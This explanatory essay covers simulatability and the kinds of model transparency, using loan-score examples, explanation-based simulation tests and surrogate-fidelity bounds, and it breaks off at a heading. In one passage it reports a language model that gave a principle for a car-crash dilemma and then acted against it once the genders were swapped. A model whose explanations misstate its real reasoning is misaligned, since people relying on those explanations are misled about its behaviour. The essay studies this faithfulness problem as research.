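# Simulatability as a property of models: whether a person can work through a model's computation

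## Three ways a model can be transparent

In machine learning, a model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole computation for a given input, in reasonable time, and arrive at the model's own prediction. A card on which a nurse adds up five numbers is simulatable, while a neural network that performs millions of multiplications for each photograph is far from simulatable. Zachary Lipton (2016) gave the word this sense in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, alongside two other kinds of transparency, one concerning the parts of a model and one concerning the procedure that trains it. Simulatability appeals to people who have to answer for a model's decisions, because they can check what the model did by redoing the computation themselves. The word is also used, as in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), for how well people predict a model's outputs after seeing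 an explanation, but that sense concerns explanations rather than models.

### Models, parameters and training

A model, in this setting, is a procedure that turns an input into a prediction. The input is a list of facts, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and the prediction is a number or a category. Most models contain parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set during training and used to make predictions. A learning algorithm does the training. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes the usual arrangement, supervised learning, in which the algorithm takes in a large collection of past inputs with their known outputs and produces a model that can predict the output for a new input. Much of the later confusion over transparency comes from mixing up the learning algorithm with the procedure the model carries out for each prediction.

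Three families of model recur in the literature. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, where each result determines the next test, until it reaches an endpoint (a leaf) that holds the prediction. A neural network consists of small units arranged in layers, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up, applies a simple fixed function, such as replacing a negative sum with zero, and passes the result on. The forward pass is the full sequence of calculations that turns one input into one output. For a linear model, it is a single line of arithmetic, and its length can be measured in multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication followed by one addition.

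### Lipton's complaint and his scheme

Lipton noted that researchers regularly called linear models interpretable and deep neural networks (those with many layers) uninterpretable, but few of them wrote down what they meant. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition, or the term was ill-defined and the claims made with it had a "quasi-scientific character". He concluded that it was ill-defined. Authors wanted interpretability in order to build trust, find causes, know whether a model would work under new conditions, inform a human decision-maker, or check for fairness, and a model that serves one of these purposes may not serve another. Lipton based this argument on his reading and gave no count of papers. Three years later, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed roughly 400 contributions and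 still found no common understanding of the term.

Lipton first separated transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training and gives information about a prediction without revealing the whole computation. Post-hoc explanations include a heat map over an image, a similar past case, and a sentence generated by a separate model. They can be useful, but they can also mislead, because a system trained to produce the explanations people like may produce plausible ones that have little to do with the prediction. Lipton pointed out that people's accounts of their own decisions are also post-hoc explanations, and that humans have none of the three forms of transparency. He did not think the division was sharp, because some post-hoc techniques try to find out what individual parameters mean, which is a question about how the model works.

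Lipton divided transparency into three kinds, according to what a person understands. Simulatability concerns the entire model. Decomposability concerns its parts, and requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm.

### One loan score at three levels

The magazine version of Lipton's paper opens with a refused loan. The applicant wants to know the reasoning, either to make a stronger application next time or to contest a false premise. Suppose, for illustration, that the bank uses this score:

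points = 2 × late payments + 3 (if debt is high) − 1 × years at current address

The bank refuses anyone with more than 4 points. An applicant with two late payments, high debt and one year at the address scores 4 + 3 − 1 = 6, so the bank refuses them.

The applicant has now simulated the whole model except for comparing her 6 points with the limit of 4. She can also try other values. Without the high debt she would have 3 points. If she kept the debt but stayed two more years at the same address, she would have 4, which is not above the limit. Real credit scores are fairly similar. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, says in its technical report that it trains its models by logistic regression (a linear model whose sum becomes a probability), and Lipton notes that it gave interpretability as a reason. The inputs include late payments and the ratio of debt to available credit. Borrowers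 can improve that ratio by asking for larger credit lines without changing their spending, so a score that is easy to follow can still be a poor measure of whether someone will repay.

A model is decomposable if each of its parts has an intuitive explanation. The loan score qualifies because "late payments" is a count anyone understands, the weight 2 means that each late payment counts for two points, and the intermediate result 4 is the part of the total that comes from payment history. But Lipton warned against accepting such explanations blindly. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also cover old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Similarly, older people move house less, so if the bank added age to the loan score, the weight on years at the address might shrink to zero or change sign. The meaning of a weight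 depends on the other inputs in the model, and the intuitive explanation tends to leave that out.

For algorithmic transparency, we also need to know where the weights 2, 3 and −1 came from. Suppose the bank has graded its past loans in points, according to how badly the borrowers repaid, and chooses the weights by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the formula's result and the recorded grade. If we picture the total error as a height above every possible choice of weights, the surface for a linear model is a bowl. It has a single lowest point as long as no input merely duplicates a combination of the others. A mathematician can prove before seeing the data that training will find that point, on this year's loans and on next year's. Lipton uses this as an example of algorithmic transparency because the shape of the error surface is known and the solution is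 provably unique. He wrote in 2016 that deep learning had no such guarantee, since its training methods were powerful in practice but nobody could say in advance that they would work on a new problem.

*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), a master's thesis, notes that someone can therefore have algorithmic transparency in this sense without understanding the finished model or how it reaches any single prediction.

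### Contemplating a model and stepping through it

Lipton described simulatability in two ways. In the strictest sense, he wrote, a model is transparent if a person can "contemplate the entire model at once". He then suggested that to fully understand a model, a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and "step through every calculation" behind the prediction in reasonable time. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) connects the two by treating a person's success at reproducing the output as a measurable proxy for the ability to contemplate the model. It adds that there is no agreed protocol for measuring this.

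Being able to take in a whole model and being able to calculate its output amount to the same thing for the loan score, but not for a large decision tree. A tree that asks 20 yes/no questions on every path has 1,048,576 leaves. A person can answer 20 questions and reach the correct leaf in a few minutes, having seen almost nothing of the tree. Other models are easier to look at than to calculate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) counts symbolic regression, a method that searches for a compact formula to fit the data, among the simulatable models. In the paper's experiments, the formulas could contain exponentials, logarithms, sines and cosines. Such a formula may fit on one line, but working it out with a pencil is slow, and most people could not do it without a table or a calculator.

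Lipton saw the difficulty with trees and proposed that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. The first fits naturally with contemplating a model, and the second with stepping through it. For example, *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a list of seven if-then rules for the risk of stroke within a year, which other researchers had derived from the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. For a 65-year-old whose only relevant history is a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of blood to the brain), the first two rules do not apply and the third gives a risk of 23.8%, so the reader stops there. The other four rules add to the model's size but not to the computation for this prediction.

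Murdoch and colleagues' own definition requires more than the ability to step through a model's computation. The intended user must be able to "internally simulate and reason about" the entire decision process for an arbitrary input. "Internally" seems to rule out pencil and paper, which Lipton's wording leaves open, and "reason about" implies more than getting the right answer. They call this a very strong constraint, which a model can generally meet only if it has few inputs and the underlying relationship is simple. Billa and colleagues combine Lipton's two phrasings, so that a person should be able to inspect the whole model at once and also calculate its output.

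None of these authors can say how long a reasonable time is. Lipton conceded that the quantity is subjective, but argued that the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. Published limits differ a good deal. The 2018 thesis gives a linear regression with at most two variables and a decision tree of depth 2, with four leaves, as examples that a person of normal cognition could manage. A two-variable limit would exclude the loan score, which has three inputs. Billa and colleagues limited their standard decision trees to a depth of 6, which allows 64 leaves, to keep them simulatable. Neither limit is based on a test of what people can do.

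### Losing one property and keeping another

Suppose the bank renames its inputs A, B and C. A clerk can still follow the instruction to compute 2 × A, add 3 if B is yes, and subtract C. With the values 2, yes and 1, he gets 6, as before. The model is just as simulatable, but it is no longer decomposable, because the clerk can't tell what A is or why it counts double. Lipton's definition of decomposability excludes models with anonymous or highly engineered inputs for this reason.

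If the bank instead extended the score to 10,000 inputs, each with a plain name and a weight, such as late payments on a phone contract, late payments on a car loan, or years in the present job, anyone could still pick out an input and say what it means. But at ten seconds per input, calculating one applicant's score by hand would take almost 28 hours without a break. The score is therefore decomposable but, on any ordinary idea of reasonable time, not simulatable.

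Decomposability can be very useful even without simulation. Murdoch and colleagues describe a similar property, modularity, which means that meaningful portions of a model's prediction process can be interpreted independently. Their example is a model that predicts the risk of death from pneumonia, with 46 inputs and records of 14,199 patients. The model adds up separate curves for single inputs and separate tables for pairs of them. Researchers who inspected these pieces found that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthmatic patients in the data had done well because hospitals treated them aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have given those patients low priority. The researchers could see this without working through a full prediction. A clerk computing the same model's predictions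 by hand, with the inputs renamed, would have subtracted the asthma term correctly every time without noticing the problem, so a correct hand calculation does not necessarily demonstrate much understanding.

From cases like these, Lipton concluded that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. Linear models lose simulatability when they have very many inputs, and decomposability when the inputs are heavily engineered. A deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The loan score is already a neural network of the smallest possible kind, with one unit, three weights and a threshold. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept such a unit (a perceptron) as simulatable, and Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, say that a network with no hidden layers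 could qualify. With a hidden layer of two units added, the forward pass takes eight multiply-adds, compared with 10,000 for the long linear score, so the model family alone does not determine whether a model is transparent.

Lipton also argued that a linear model can be less decomposable than a neural network. Neural networks usually take raw or lightly processed inputs, such as a patient's measurements in sequence. A linear model often needs elaborate hand-made inputs to perform as well, and these mean less to a reader. The linear model then offers more algorithmic transparency but less decomposability. Lipton supported this with one case of his own, from clinical records, so it is a claim about what often happens, not a law. He advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which definition it meets.

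### The levels as a ladder

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues nested the three levels that Lipton had listed separately. In their survey, a simulatable model is also decomposable, and a decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. A model can lose these properties as it grows. A small decision tree is simulatable, a larger one is only decomposable, and a very large one with complicated inputs is only algorithmically transparent. They describe the same pattern for linear models, lists of rules and several other families.

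The loan score does not fit this hierarchy. With its inputs renamed, it is simulatable but not decomposable. It can also lose algorithmic transparency without any change to the formula. Suppose that, instead of using least squares, a bank employee tried whole-number points on last year's files until the refusals looked right to him, and happened to stop at 2, 3 and −1. Every applicant would get the same score as before, and every weight would have the same interpretation. But there would be no proof that a second employee with the same files would have stopped at the same numbers, or that the method would work next year. The small network with two hidden units is another counterexample. It is usually neither decomposable nor algorithmically transparent, since its hidden units need not stand for anything and its training may produce different weights from different starting points.

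| Model | A person can step through it | Every part has a meaning | Training has a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan score, weights from least squares | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, inputs renamed A, B, C | yes | no | yes |
| Score with 10,000 named inputs, least squares | no | yes | yes, given enough varied records |
| Loan score, points from trial and error | yes | yes | no |
| Network with two hidden units | yes | usually no | no |

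The ladder, in which simulatability includes decomposability and both include algorithmic transparency, has some merit. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues require that a person be able to "think and reason" about a simulatable model as a whole, and that linear models have readable inputs. Under this richer definition, simulatability does include decomposability, and the clerk who works with boxes A, B and C without knowing what they mean is not simulating the model. The ladder also fits what commonly happens as a model with sensible inputs grows, which is that people lose their grasp of the whole before they lose the meaning of the parts. But it has no name for the clerk's ability to get the right answer without knowing what the answer is about. Using "simulatability" only for stepping through the computation, as Lipton's definition allows, leaves open whether that ability brings understanding.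 Even the richer definition does not make algorithmic transparency part of the other two, because reasoning about a finished formula cannot provide a guarantee about its training.

Later papers have used the levels in at least three ways. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) repeats the hierarchy, but in the order simulatability, decomposability, algorithmic transparency, with each level including the characteristics of the one before. Read literally, this makes every algorithmically transparent model simulatable, which the score with 10,000 inputs refutes. The order is probably a mistake. Billa and colleagues, who compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, gave each method one primary dimension: simulatability for trees and symbolic regression, decomposability for linear and additive models, and algorithmic transparency for two others. This scheme doesn't nest the levels,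 but labeling a whole family hides the difference between a linear model with three inputs and one with 10,000. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) is closest to Lipton. It states two separate requirements for a model meant for biologists. A biologist should be able to carry out the computation for one example step by step in reasonable time, and each part should have a meaning she can inspect in isolation, so she can check it against known biology.

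### From the learning algorithm to the path from input to output

The meaning of "algorithmic" also changed, though less noticeably. Lipton meant the algorithm that trains the model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues begin their entry on algorithmic transparency with the user's ability to understand how the model gets from its input to any given output. They then write "put it differently" and turn to the error surface of a linear model, but that surface is part of training. As the 2018 thesis observed, a person can know its shape without knowing how the model made a particular prediction.

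Belle and Papantonis define algorithmic transparency as the ability to understand the procedure a model follows to generate its output. The only general requirement is that the user can inspect the model by mathematical analysis. Their example is the method of nearest neighbours, which finds the stored case most similar to the new one and gives the new one the same category. Billa and colleagues write that the mathematical process from input to output must be "fully open" to scrutiny. They count both nearest neighbours and naive Bayes as algorithmically transparent. Naive Bayes combines the probabilities of the separate inputs as if the inputs were independent.

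The forward pass of a neural network with published weights is a list of multiplications, additions and simple fixed functions. Anyone with the file can look up each number, and no step is secret or mathematically obscure. Under either paper's wording, such a network ought to count as algorithmically transparent, however many billions of parameters it has. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a recent survey, comes close to this view when it classes language models as "transparent" if their architecture and parameters are disclosed and opaque if their internals are closed. Yet Belle and Papantonis mark all three levels as not applicable to multi-layer networks. They explain that complex models fall short because the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) is elusive and training only approximates a solution. Those are Lipton's grounds and concern the learning algorithm,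 so the verdict on neural networks still rests on the earlier definition.

A defender could answer that nearest neighbours is open in a way that a large network is not, since one sentence can explain what it does and why a given case came out as it did. That seems right, but the network's procedure can also be described briefly, up to a point (multiply, add, replace negatives by zero, repeat). We lack an account of what the intermediate numbers stand for, and that is a failure of decomposability, which already has a name. The shifted definition also excludes too much, if we accept the surveys' verdicts. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues deny every form of transparency to support vector machines, classifiers that separate two categories by the widest possible margin. Standard training for these classifiers has a bowl-shaped error surface, much like that of a linear model, so they have a good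 claim to algorithmic transparency on Lipton's definition.

*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) summarises a rival three-way division by Creel. Functional transparency is knowledge of how the algorithm works as a whole, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises it, and run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion. Creel holds that a person may have any one of these without the others and that their usefulness depends on the task. Stepping through the loan score for one applicant gives something like run transparency. Publishing the weights of a large network lets a machine record every number in a run, but this is still far from a person following the run.

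Simulatability depends on disclosure in one respect, because Lipton assumes that the person has the input and the parameters, and someone has to provide them. If the bank keeps its points secret, the refused applicant cannot work out her score of 6, even though the score is as simple as before. The bank could fix this by printing the points in one line on the refusal letter. If the score had 10,000 inputs, she would need until the next day to add up the points, even if the bank printed them all.

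## Simulating a model compared with simulating from an explanation

Researchers use "simulation" both for calculating a model's output and for guessing it from an explanation, although a person can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, a bank whose model is too large to print in a letter can still send a refused applicant an explanation, such as "Your late payments counted most." She cannot calculate her result from that sentence, but she may be able to guess what the bank would have decided if she had paid on time.

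### The two tasks in one notation

Let f be the model, θ its parameters, x an input and f(x) the output. To simulate the model, a person calculates f(x) from x, θ and the procedure (the operations and their order). If she can do this in reasonable time, the model is simulatable in Lipton's sense. For the loan score, x consists of three facts about the applicant, and θ consists of the points 2, 3 and −1 and the limit of 4.

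In an explanation-level simulation test, an explanation e takes the place of θ and the procedure. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two such tests. In forward simulation, a participant sees x and e and must predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees x, f(x) and e, and must say what has to change in x for the model to give a different, desired output. A refused loan applicant who wonders how to get the loan next year faces this second task.

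Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, altered the second test. They edited the input themselves, giving x′, and asked participants to predict f(x′), which was easier to run with many people than asking for creative edits. They also called a model simulatable when "a person can predict its behavior on new inputs", a definition that mentions neither parameters nor calculation. They scored an explanation method by the difference it made:

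gain = accuracy with e − accuracy without e

The subtraction matters because people can often predict a model's output without an explanation. One of the models in the experiment classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and was right about 81% of the time. A participant who ignored the model and judged every sentence correctly would have matched its output equally often. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test cases on which the model was wrong half the time, so that giving the true answer every time would match the model only half the time. They also made participants answer every question, so that a method could not do well with explanations that applied to very few inputs. In the forward test, they kept the explained examples separate from the test examples. LIME, one of the methods they tested, fits a small linear model to the larger model's outputs around a single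 input, and its explanations include the predicted output, so a participant who saw the LIME explanation for a test case could have read off the answer.

### Coverage, success and blame

A claim that the loan score is simulatable covers every applicant, because the instructions lead to an answer whatever the three facts are. An explanation, by contrast, may have no bearing on a new case. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) therefore asks annotators whether the explanation logically entails an answer to a changed question. If it doesn't, the question counts as unsimulatable and is excluded from the score, which is the share of the remaining predictions that match the model's answers. In one of the paper's examples, a language model says that a monkey would not outlive a human because people live about 80 years on average. That figure would not entail an answer to a changed question about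 a tortoise. A high score therefore describes only those changed questions in the sample for which the explanation entails an answer.

The standard of success also differs. A hand calculation that doesn't end in f(x) contains a mistake, but an explanation succeeds if it helps people predict the model's output correctly more often, even if they are still often wrong.

When a clerk gets the wrong total for an applicant, a second clerk can check the working and find the mistake. If there is no mistake and the first clerk ran out of time, the model was too long for him. A wrong prediction from an explanation is harder to trace. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) notes that both kinds of simulation test measure an explanation's faithfulness (whether it matches what the model does) and its intelligibility (whether people can follow it) at once. Hase and Bansal describe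 a review that called a film "bittersweet", which the model classed as positive. The edited version called the film "teary" and changed a few other words, and the model classed it as negative. One explanation method gave the single word "bittersweet" as the condition for the positive output, so its explanation did not apply to the edited review. LIME's explanation did apply, but it gave the changed words such small weights that a reader would have expected the output to stay the same. Only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct, and a reader cannot tell from that score alone which explanation was irrelevant and which was misleading.

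Success can be just as hard to interpret. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested language models instead of human participants, again with balanced cases. The predictors scored above 0.7 on several data sets with no explanation or example, only a description of the task and the names of the categories. To score that high, they must have reproduced at least 40% of the model's mistakes. When the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as Class_1, the best explanations were ones that named the category, which revealed what each label stood for but gave no information about how the model worked.

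The result depends on the predictor as well. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the same explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 0.30 and that of a stronger one by about 0.15, because the stronger one already predicted fairly well without them. The gain depends on the combination of explanation, predictor and test cases, so it would be a mistake to report it as a property of f.

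### Good predictions about an opaque model

Large language models provide the clearest cases of an opaque model with a helpful explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, put questions to 18 of them, based on records such as a patient's heart data, and collected an answer and a written explanation for each. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a similar record that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. Since a predictor that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

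normalised gain = (accuracy with e − accuracy without e) / (1 − accuracy without e)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 0.3. The measured values ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so the best models' explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. In a smaller study, Hong and Roth found that such explanations also helped human participants.

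The predictors did this without seeing any weights, and some of the 18 models were proprietary, so outsiders could not have obtained their weights. The study tested the models' written explanations, which did not make the models themselves any less opaque.

The explanation could also be wrong about the model's behavior, which the parameters cannot be. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would again not swerve. Anyone able to carry out the forward pass for the second question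 would have got the right answer.

### A calculation that nobody can anticipate

For the reverse case, suppose a bank gives each application a number and does this three times: square the number, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. If the final number is even, the bank grants the loan. Application 25 becomes 20, then 98, then 10, so the bank grants it. Application 26 becomes 71, 93 and 65, so the bank refuses it. Application 27 becomes 23, 25 and 20, so the bank grants it.

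A clerk with a pencil can do each of these in a few minutes, so the model is simulatable. But the answers for 25 and 26 don't help predict the answer for 27. An explanation could add little unless it gave the rule itself or a table of all 101 possible answers, which somebody would have to calculate first. The applicant in 26 can find out what would have helped her only by trying other numbers.

An applicant can calculate the ordinary loan score and also anticipate the effect of a change without starting again, because each fact moves the total by the same amount whatever the other facts are. Lipton's definition does not require this regularity. Hase and Bansal value prediction as a sign that a person understands why the model produces its outputs. But someone working through the scrambled rule, like the clerk with the renamed inputs, can predict every output correctly without that understanding.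 Whether the rule is simulatable under Hase and Bansal's definition depends on whether participants may use a pencil, which the definition does not specify.

### When the explanation is the model itself

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a test that depended only on the quality of the explanation, whether it was "the model itself or a post-hoc interpretation of a black-box model". If the explanation consists of the model's parameters and the procedure for computing its output, forward simulation becomes the task in Lipton's definition of simulatability. Such an explanation cannot be unfaithful to the model, so a wrong answer must come from the person or the length and difficulty of the calculation.

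The two notions coincide only if the experimenter sets the test up for calculation. Hase and Bansal did not let participants look back at the learning examples while predicting, and some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. Under that rule, a test on the loan score would partly measure how well people remember the numbers 2, 3 and −1. It would also make no sense here to keep explanations from revealing the answers, because the full model is simulatable precisely because it reveals every answer to anyone prepared to do the arithmetic. A fair test would let participants see the formula while predicting, allow pencil and paper, and record the time.

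Correct answers are also stronger evidence that a participant can predict further cases when he works from the model itself. If a clerk scores 20 applicants correctly from the formula, we can expect him to score the 21st correctly, because the steps are the same. He might also predict 20 decisions correctly from a written explanation, but the 21st may depend on something the explanation left out. Even results from a full model call for some caution, since 20 cases run through a decision tree may all have taken short paths.

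### Surrogates and the agreement they guarantee

A surrogate model g is a simpler model fitted to imitate the outputs of f. The bank might keep its large network and publish a short points formula that usually gives the same decision. A person can work through all of g, so g may itself be simulatable in the full sense, but she is using it as an explanation of f. Her prediction of f's output can be wrong because she miscalculates g's output or because g's output differs from f's.

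For yes-or-no outputs, we can work out how far two separate measurements constrain the final result. Let a be the share of inputs on which the person's answer matches the surrogate's output, and let p be the surrogate's fidelity, the share on which its output matches the original model's. Both shares must be measured on the same inputs. Let q be the share on which both matches hold. The share on which neither holds is then 1 − a − p + q.

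The person agrees with the original model if both matches hold. She also agrees with it if neither holds, because with only two possible outputs a second error reverses the first. If the original model's output is "refuse", the surrogate's is "grant" and the person misreads the surrogate, she ends up with "refuse". Adding the two shares gives

agreement = 1 − a − p + 2q

The overlap q cannot be larger than the smaller of a and p. Nor can it be less than a + p − 1, or less than zero. Putting in the largest and smallest values of q gives

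|a + p − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − p|

Suppose a person reproduces the surrogate with accuracy 0.90, and the surrogate has fidelity 0.85. That fidelity is about as good as one can expect from some popular methods. According to Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, the best performer in one comparison of feature-importance methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output, only approached 85% agreement with the original. The person's agreement with the original model lies between 0.75 and 0.95. If her mistakes are independent of the surrogate's, it is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78. The possibilities per 100 applicants are as follows.

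| Overlap of the mistakes | Both match | Only the person errs | Only the surrogate errs | Both err | Person agrees with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 75 |
| As expected by chance | 76.5 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 78 |
| As large as possible | 85 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 95 |

In the last row, the person does better than the surrogate she is using. This could happen if she has some sense of how the bank decides and departs from the published formula just where it goes wrong. If she applies the formula without mistakes, a equals 1 and both bounds equal p, which gives 85% agreement. With three or more possible outputs, a second error may not cancel the first, so the lower bound becomes a + p − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. The upper bound is unchanged.

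A fidelity of 0.85 can also mean very little. If the bank refuses 85 of every 100 applicants, the surrogate "refuse everyone" has this fidelity, and anyone can predict its output without error, but it is useless to an applicant who wants to know what to change. We therefore need to compare a surrogate's fidelity with that of a constant guess, for the same reason that Hase and Bansal needed a baseline.

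We also need to know which inputs the fidelity figure covers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that most surrogates only have to agree with the original on a finite set of instances, but it also covers methods that require agreement on every input in the domain. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes an intermediate standard, in which the surrogate must reproduce every output observed so far but isn't guaranteed to match the next one or claimed to represent the original's true reasoning. Fidelity on a stated set may be easier to reach if the set is small. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) uses a toy example to show that a linear model can closely match a complicated classifier within the right region, even if it could hardly imitate the classifier everywhere. The surrogate then describes only that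 region, so a published formula fitted to applicants in their thirties may be badly wrong about a pensioner.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, advocates replacing opaque models with interpretable ones in high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and someone who cannot tell which cases those are cannot trust either the explanation or the model.

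The first step confuses having the same outputs with having the same computation. A network with thousands of hidden units could give the same decision as the loan score for every possible applicant. The score would then be a perfect surrogate, and Rudin is right that the bank could discard the network. But her further claim that the original model would be interpretable does not follow under Lipton's definition, because a person who computes the score gets the network's output without doing any of the network's calculations. Simulatability is a property of a particular procedure with particular parameters, so another model with the same outputs may lack it.

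The argument about the unknown 10% is strong when an imperfect surrogate is used to explain one person's case. A refused applicant cannot tell from the overall figure whether she is among the exceptions. The bank could run both models on her file and confirm that the decisions match, but she still would not know whether they match for the same reasons. Rudin's other argument is that a surrogate can match a model's predictions while using different information. In American data on criminal defendants, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate that uses race may reproduce the predictions of a model that does not. Rudin thinks this may have happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. A high value of p would not have exposed such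 an error. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) similarly concludes that when an open language model is used as a stand-in for a closed one, matching predictions do not imply that both models relied on the same parts of the input.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that surrogates compute something different from the original model and are imperfectly faithful to it, but argues that they can still give significant understanding. Scientists learn a lot from models they know to be false in some respects. Students who learn Newtonian mechanics come to understand why objects fall, although general relativity is more accurate. Fleisher's example from machine learning is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. LIME's small linear models showed that the classifier was relying on the snow in the pictures, which warned its developers that it would fail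 on other photographs. The developers did not need the surrogate to be right about every image to learn this.

The reply only works if the purpose is stated and the errors don't undermine it. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, argue that a simplified model is useful to people who know where it holds and where it fails, but can mislead laypeople who don't. Sullivan, who is sympathetic to Fleisher's comparison with science, adds that the simplifications must be harmless. The ideal gas law ignores interactions between particles, which make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature. But a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution cut off the spread from roads at 5 kilometres while letting the spread from farms run much further, so it overstated farms' share of the pollution. Sullivan found that feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations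 often fail this standard.

Whether a surrogate is good enough for the bank depends on its use. A surrogate with fidelity 0.85 may be good enough for an auditor who wants to know whether late payments matter much overall, provided the 15% of mismatches do not hide a group for whom late payments matter differently. It is not good enough to give as the reason for refusing a particular person. Rudin suggests calling such models summaries of predictions, or trends, instead of explanations. That would settle part of the dispute, since a summary can be useful without describing how the model reached any single decision.

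### Whether every model comes with an explanation

One might object that simulating a model is no different from simulating from an explanation, because people only ever see a representation of the model, such as the loan formula on a refusal letter, a diagram of a decision tree or a file of weights. On this view, the parameters and the procedure are just another explanation e, perhaps a very detailed one. Sokol and Vogt (2023) lend the objection some support in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, where they call the line between interpretable models and post-hoc explanation vague because people may have to process even a transparent model further before they get any useful insight from it.

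People always need a display, but only some displays let them recover the model's own steps for every input. The formula in the letter does, as does a complete drawing of a tree, but a bar chart of the three most important inputs does not. But suppose the letter rounds the bank's real weights of 2.1, 3.2 and −0.9 to 2, 3 and −1. An applicant with one late payment, high debt and one year at her address scores 4.4 with the real weights, so the bank refuses her. With the rounded weights she scores 4, which is not above the limit. The letter's formula is then a surrogate with a fidelity below 1, and she would have no way of knowing this until her own result failed to match the bank's.

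The objection does show that simulatability depends partly on layout. A tree printed as one long paragraph of nested conditions takes longer to follow than the same tree drawn as a diagram, and this could decide whether a person can follow it in a reasonable time. It seems fair to judge a model by its clearest complete display. Sokol and Vogt's point about further processing is compatible with this standard. A chart of how an applicant's points fall with each year at the same address would explain a model that a person could already simulate without the chart. If the bank printed the chart beside the formula, the applicant could use the chart to decide how long to wait and the formula to check that the wait would be long enough.

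## How many steps a person could follow

Whether a person could work through a model in reasonable time depends on how many steps there are and how long each one takes. At 10 seconds per multiply-add, a person has time to find the weight, multiply it by a small number and write down the new total. This rate is an assumption, although researchers have measured how people's speed and accuracy change with the number of operations. Someone might work out 2 × 3 in one second and need a minute for 0.0173 × 2.41, so the table also gives times at those speeds. A comparison in a decision tree counts as one step, and all times assume work without breaks.

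| Model | Steps for one prediction | At 1 second | At 10 seconds | At 60 seconds | Reading the whole model, one item a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with six items | 6 | 6 seconds | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Linear model with 1,000 inputs | 1,000 | 17 minutes | 2 h 47 min | 16 h 40 min | 17 minutes |
| Full decision tree of depth 20 | 20 | 20 seconds | 3 min 20 s | 20 minutes | 24 days |
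| Mistral Large 4, one token | about 52 billion | 1,650 years | 16,500 years | 99,000 years | 33,000 years |

Whether the linear model or the tree is more simulatable depends on which of Lipton's two subtypes we use. Working out a prediction takes a fiftieth as long with the tree as with the linear model, but the tree has about two million tests and leaves to read, compared with the linear model's 1,000 weights.

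The table also assumes that nobody makes a mistake. If a careful clerk gets one step in 1,000 wrong, she has a 98% chance of getting through the tree's 20 comparisons without an error, but only a 37% chance of getting through the linear model's 1,000 multiply-adds. She would probably do the longer calculation twice and compare the totals, which doubles the time.

### A model with a trillion parameters

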